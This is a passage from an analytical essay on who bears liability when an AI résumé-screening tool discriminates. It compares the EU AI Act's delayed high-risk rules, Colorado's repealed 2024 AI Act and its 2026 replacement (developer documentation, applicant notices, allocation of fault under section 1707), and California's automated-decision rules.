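The Act imposes compliance duties but creates no right to compensation, so a rejected applicant would normally sue the employer under national equality law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make AI liability claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they only compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job opportunity. In hiring, then, the developer does most of the work to prevent discrimination, while the employer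 is still more likely to be sued.

None of this has been tested, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards developers needed were not ready. The EU adopted new dates in 2026.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
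| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring tool on sale to private employers by December 2027 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. A developer could avoid the rules for some time by leaving an old model largely unchanged, though few software companies would want to do that.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

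Colorado's first law came close to the shared position. Boudjalis notes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* that the governor signed it on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first American state with a comprehensive AI law. The Act required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment.

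The résumé tool's developer would have had to tell customers how it had evaluated the tool for discrimination before selling it, and what it had done to reduce the risk. An employer would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment, renewed every year and after any substantial change to the tool. Either company would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that the tool had caused discrimination. Employers with fewer than 50 staff would have been exempt from much of this if they did not train the tool on their own data.

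Reasonable care is a flexible standard. If searching for a less discriminatory algorithm became easy and common, a developer that never did so might be in breach of its duty even though the statute had not changed. But in 2024 nobody could say exactly how much testing was enough. The Act reduced this uncertainty by presuming that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out the specific duties, though the attorney general could still argue otherwise.

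Businesses said the obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026. The governor set up a working group, whose draft replaced most of the Act's governance requirements with disclosure duties. In April the AI company xAI sued to block the Act. The attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed on 27 April not to enforce it for the time being, according to the technology consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that a federal executive order against state AI laws had complicated matters further.

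The lawsuit probably hurried the repeal but cannot fully explain it, since the legislature had already delayed the Act before xAI sued. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. The House passed it 57 to 6, the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

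Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general.

### What Colorado developers must now give deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, much as Judge Lin did in the Workday case.

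Under section 1702, a developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data that trained the system, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks, and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review; and
- the information the deployer needs for its notices to consumers.

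An employer that received only these documents could not predict the résumé tool's impact ratio at the employer's own cut-off, because the statute does not require the developer to test for bias or to disclose which outcome the model predicts or how it performs by group. A developer that has measured a ratio of 0.65 at a cut-off of 85 arguably must report it as a "known" limitation, but one that has never measured the ratio has nothing to report. The law therefore does little to remove developers' existing reason not to measure it.

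Its rules on changes are better. A developer must tell deployers about updates likely to affect the system's outputs or performance, including changes to default settings, such as raising the résumé tool's default cut-off from 70 to 80. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, and the developer's records must include version identifiers and change logs. An applicant who complains in November about a score from June would have a better chance of learning which version produced it.

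Developers may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if they do. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would also require a developer to cite its legal authority for withholding anything and find a way to meet the documentation duty without revealing the secret. Under the draft, the developer's instructions should cover methods for monitoring the system, including analyzing aggregate data where appropriate.

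That draft also calls integrators "midstream developers". A company that builds a résumé tool on another company's language model would have to obtain, as far as possible, any documents the original developer had created under the Act and pass them on to employers. But a company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge, so it may not have created any documents.

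Colorado and the EU also differ in how they treat a company that builds its own model. In Colorado, a bank that uses its own credit model and supplies it to nobody else is only a deployer. This matters little for section 1702, since the bank would otherwise be writing documents for itself. For the same reason, the small company with the chatbot does not take on a developer's duties in Colorado, though it would in the EU.

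### What Colorado deployers owe applicants

Sections 1704 and 1705 concern the people affected. An employer must give notice before it uses the résumé tool, and can do so through a prominent public notice such as a link on its application page. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also tell the applicant, who may not have known that another company was involved, how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

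The applicant can ask the employer to correct inaccurate data, such as a latest job that the parser missed, and to have a person reconsider the decision. They cannot demand that the employer correct a score, and the employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 10,000 people a year will probably say it cannot reconsider them all.

These rights can fix individual mistakes but are poorly suited to finding discrimination. A woman who receives an accurate notice still does not know whether the tool selected men at twice the rate of women, and the employer does not have to calculate either rate.

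Hospitals and other health-care organisations covered by federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt from the documentation and notice rules, except when they hire. Insurers generally count as complying in their insurance business if they follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms. The statute would therefore have done little about the algorithm that predicted cost.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation that it thinks can be corrected, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, so an employer that sent no notices to thousands of applicants could owe a large sum. But the legislature gave the department only $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law applies for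 only half of that year, but New York's experience still suggests that someone working two days a week will find few of the employers who have wrongly decided that the law does not cover them.

### How section 1707 divides the fault

Section 1707 covers lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Either the developer or the deployer may be held liable, and courts must allocate relative fault between them, but the section lists no factors for measuring it. Lawyers will presumably argue about who had the information and who controlled the outcome, so the factual claims behind the developer-first argument could come up again as evidence in individual cases.

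A developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" and the system materially influenced the decision. The employer stays liable for its own acts, and neither company can defend itself by saying that it used AI or complied with the rest of the law.

Suppose an employer in Denver uses the résumé tool to rank applicants for office jobs, as the developer advertises, and interviews everyone who scores above 85. A rejected woman sues both companies, proves discrimination and wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 60% at fault because it trained the model to imitate past recruiters and never looked for an alternative. It finds the employer 40% at fault because it chose a high cut-off and never checked its results. The developer owes $60,000 and the employer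 $40,000.

Colorado voids indemnity clauses that would make either company pay for the other's discrimination. Their contract therefore could not require the employer to reimburse the developer's $60,000 or the developer to cover the employer's $40,000. Both may still buy insurance, and the developer may still raise its prices.

If the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000. Joint and several liability would let her recover the full amount from either company, but section 1707 does not itself impose it. Another bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have imposed it for any violation of law that resulted from a deployer's use of a developer's system. That would protect applicants better, but an employer could end up paying for harm caused by a model it had no way to fix.

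Dividing the fault also changes what each company gains from taking care. In the earlier example with 400 customers, an employer's own check was worth its cost only if the employer expected to pay for at least half of the harm. An employer that expects to pay 40% might skip the check, although a court could then raise its share for skipping it.

Now suppose the employer uses the tool to hire lorry drivers, although the developer's documents say it is only for office jobs. If nothing in the marketing, the settings or the contract suggests using it for driving jobs either, the developer is not liable under section 1707, even if a flaw in its model caused the disparity. The employer is liable for the whole $100,000. Provided the developer has supplied the documents that section 1702 requires, the ban on indemnity clauses does not protect the employer, so their contract could also make the employer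 pay the developer's legal costs.

Because the statute's list uses "or", a narrow description gives a developer only limited protection. If its sales staff had demonstrated the tool to haulage companies, or its menu offered "driver" as a type of job, the applicant could argue that the developer had marketed or configured the tool for that use. The applicant could make the same argument if the tool had a button for rejecting applicants automatically, even though the model card advised against doing so. A developer might reply that it escapes liability for a use its documents forbid because it did not "document" that use. That reading would make the rest of the list almost pointless, but no court has yet ruled on it.

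Knowing about a use is apparently not enough. Even if 300 of 400 customers use the tool for drivers and the developer can see this in its records, it still has a good argument that it never intended, marketed or configured the tool for that use. The EU is stricter, because developers there must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risks before sale.

It is also uncertain how much section 1707 adds to an applicant's rights. The statute creates no new right to sue, so an applicant still needs a claim under an existing discrimination law. A developer may argue that those laws cover employers but not their suppliers. The applicant would reply that the legislature would hardly have written that a developer "may be held liable" if developers never could be. The Colorado limits do not apply to federal claims such as Mobley's.

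### The draft rules and their critics

The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices and on applicants' rights by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a deadline of 23 September for a revised draft, but the department published it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. No report of final rules had appeared by early December. Davis Polk writes that the law will take effect in January only if the rules are finished by then, but the statute's effective-date provision contains no such condition.

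Much of the dispute concerns which tools the law covers. The fullest account of the October draft is *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, in which Crenshaw (2026) opposes parts of it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Under the draft, a score would be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information.

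Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may agree with the tool for independent reasons. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove causation. If the tool gives 60% of applicants a low score, and a recruiter who ignores the score rejects 90% of all applicants, about 54% of applicants will get both a low score and a rejection by chance. But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how its recruiters work. The presumption would also make it harder for employers to exempt themselves, as they could in New York.

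The October draft would also require employers to disclose an applicant's final score or rank on request, as personal data, and to name the sources of the data that they and their vendors used. Crenshaw says that tracing every source is unworkable and that scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The objection to tracing has some merit for a small employer, which may be unable to make a vendor disclose its sources. The objection about scores is weaker, because a single applicant who learns that they scored 55 learns very little about how the model works.

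Other business groups mostly want narrower coverage and more time. The trade association CCIA (2026) argues that "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups asked at the October hearing for a later start. The department has offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this offer does not bind it. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wants liability rules that place responsibility on whoever is best positioned to manage the risk. That is close to the cheapest-cost-avoider principle, which would often place responsibility on CTA's own members.

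Consumer groups think the law makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), asked the department in July to close loopholes in the statute. At the October hearing, as EPIC reports, its lawyer Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The statute's wording, particularly its limit on human review, gives some support to this criticism. But rules can only clarify what the legislature enacted, so the department could not restore the impact assessments or the duty of reasonable care.

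### What remains of the xAI lawsuit

Accounts differ on what effect the lawsuit has now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. But xAI had challenged the 2024 Act, and the replacement law did not yet exist when the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. His office has since prepared to apply the new law from January, and no court appears to have blocked it.

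Companies could bring a new challenge, but the replacement law may be harder to challenge because it requires less of developers and no longer includes a duty to prevent discrimination. Developers must still describe their products' risks and limitations to customers, and companies that dislike disclosure laws may object to that requirement.

### California's rules for the company that uses the tool

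California's rules on automated decisions also start to bind companies on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's consumer-privacy law and mainly regulate deployers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only to companies above thresholds such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's law has no general exemption for small organisations and also covers non-profits.

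The California rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If an employer's recruiters know how to interpret the résumé tool's score, consider it along with each application and can overrule it, they are involved enough to keep the employer outside those rules. Colorado's law would probably still cover the employer, because the score is more than a trivial factor and can affect who gets an interview.

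Covered applicants get somewhat more in California. Before using the tool, the employer must explain how it works and what part people play in the decision. In general, the employer must also let applicants opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. It need not offer an opt-out for a hiring tool that it uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

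To rely on that exception, an employer needs evidence that the tool works and does not discriminate, and the developer holds much of that evidence. California has no counterpart to Colorado's section 1702, which requires developers to supply listed documents and notices of updates. The closest provision, in the state's separate rules on privacy risk assessments, is narrower. It requires a business that supplies such a tool to share the facts it has that the customer needs for its own assessment. Otherwise the employer has to obtain the evidence by contract. Developers that sell in both states may give California customers the documents they have to write for Colorado, but those documents need not include any results by race or sex.
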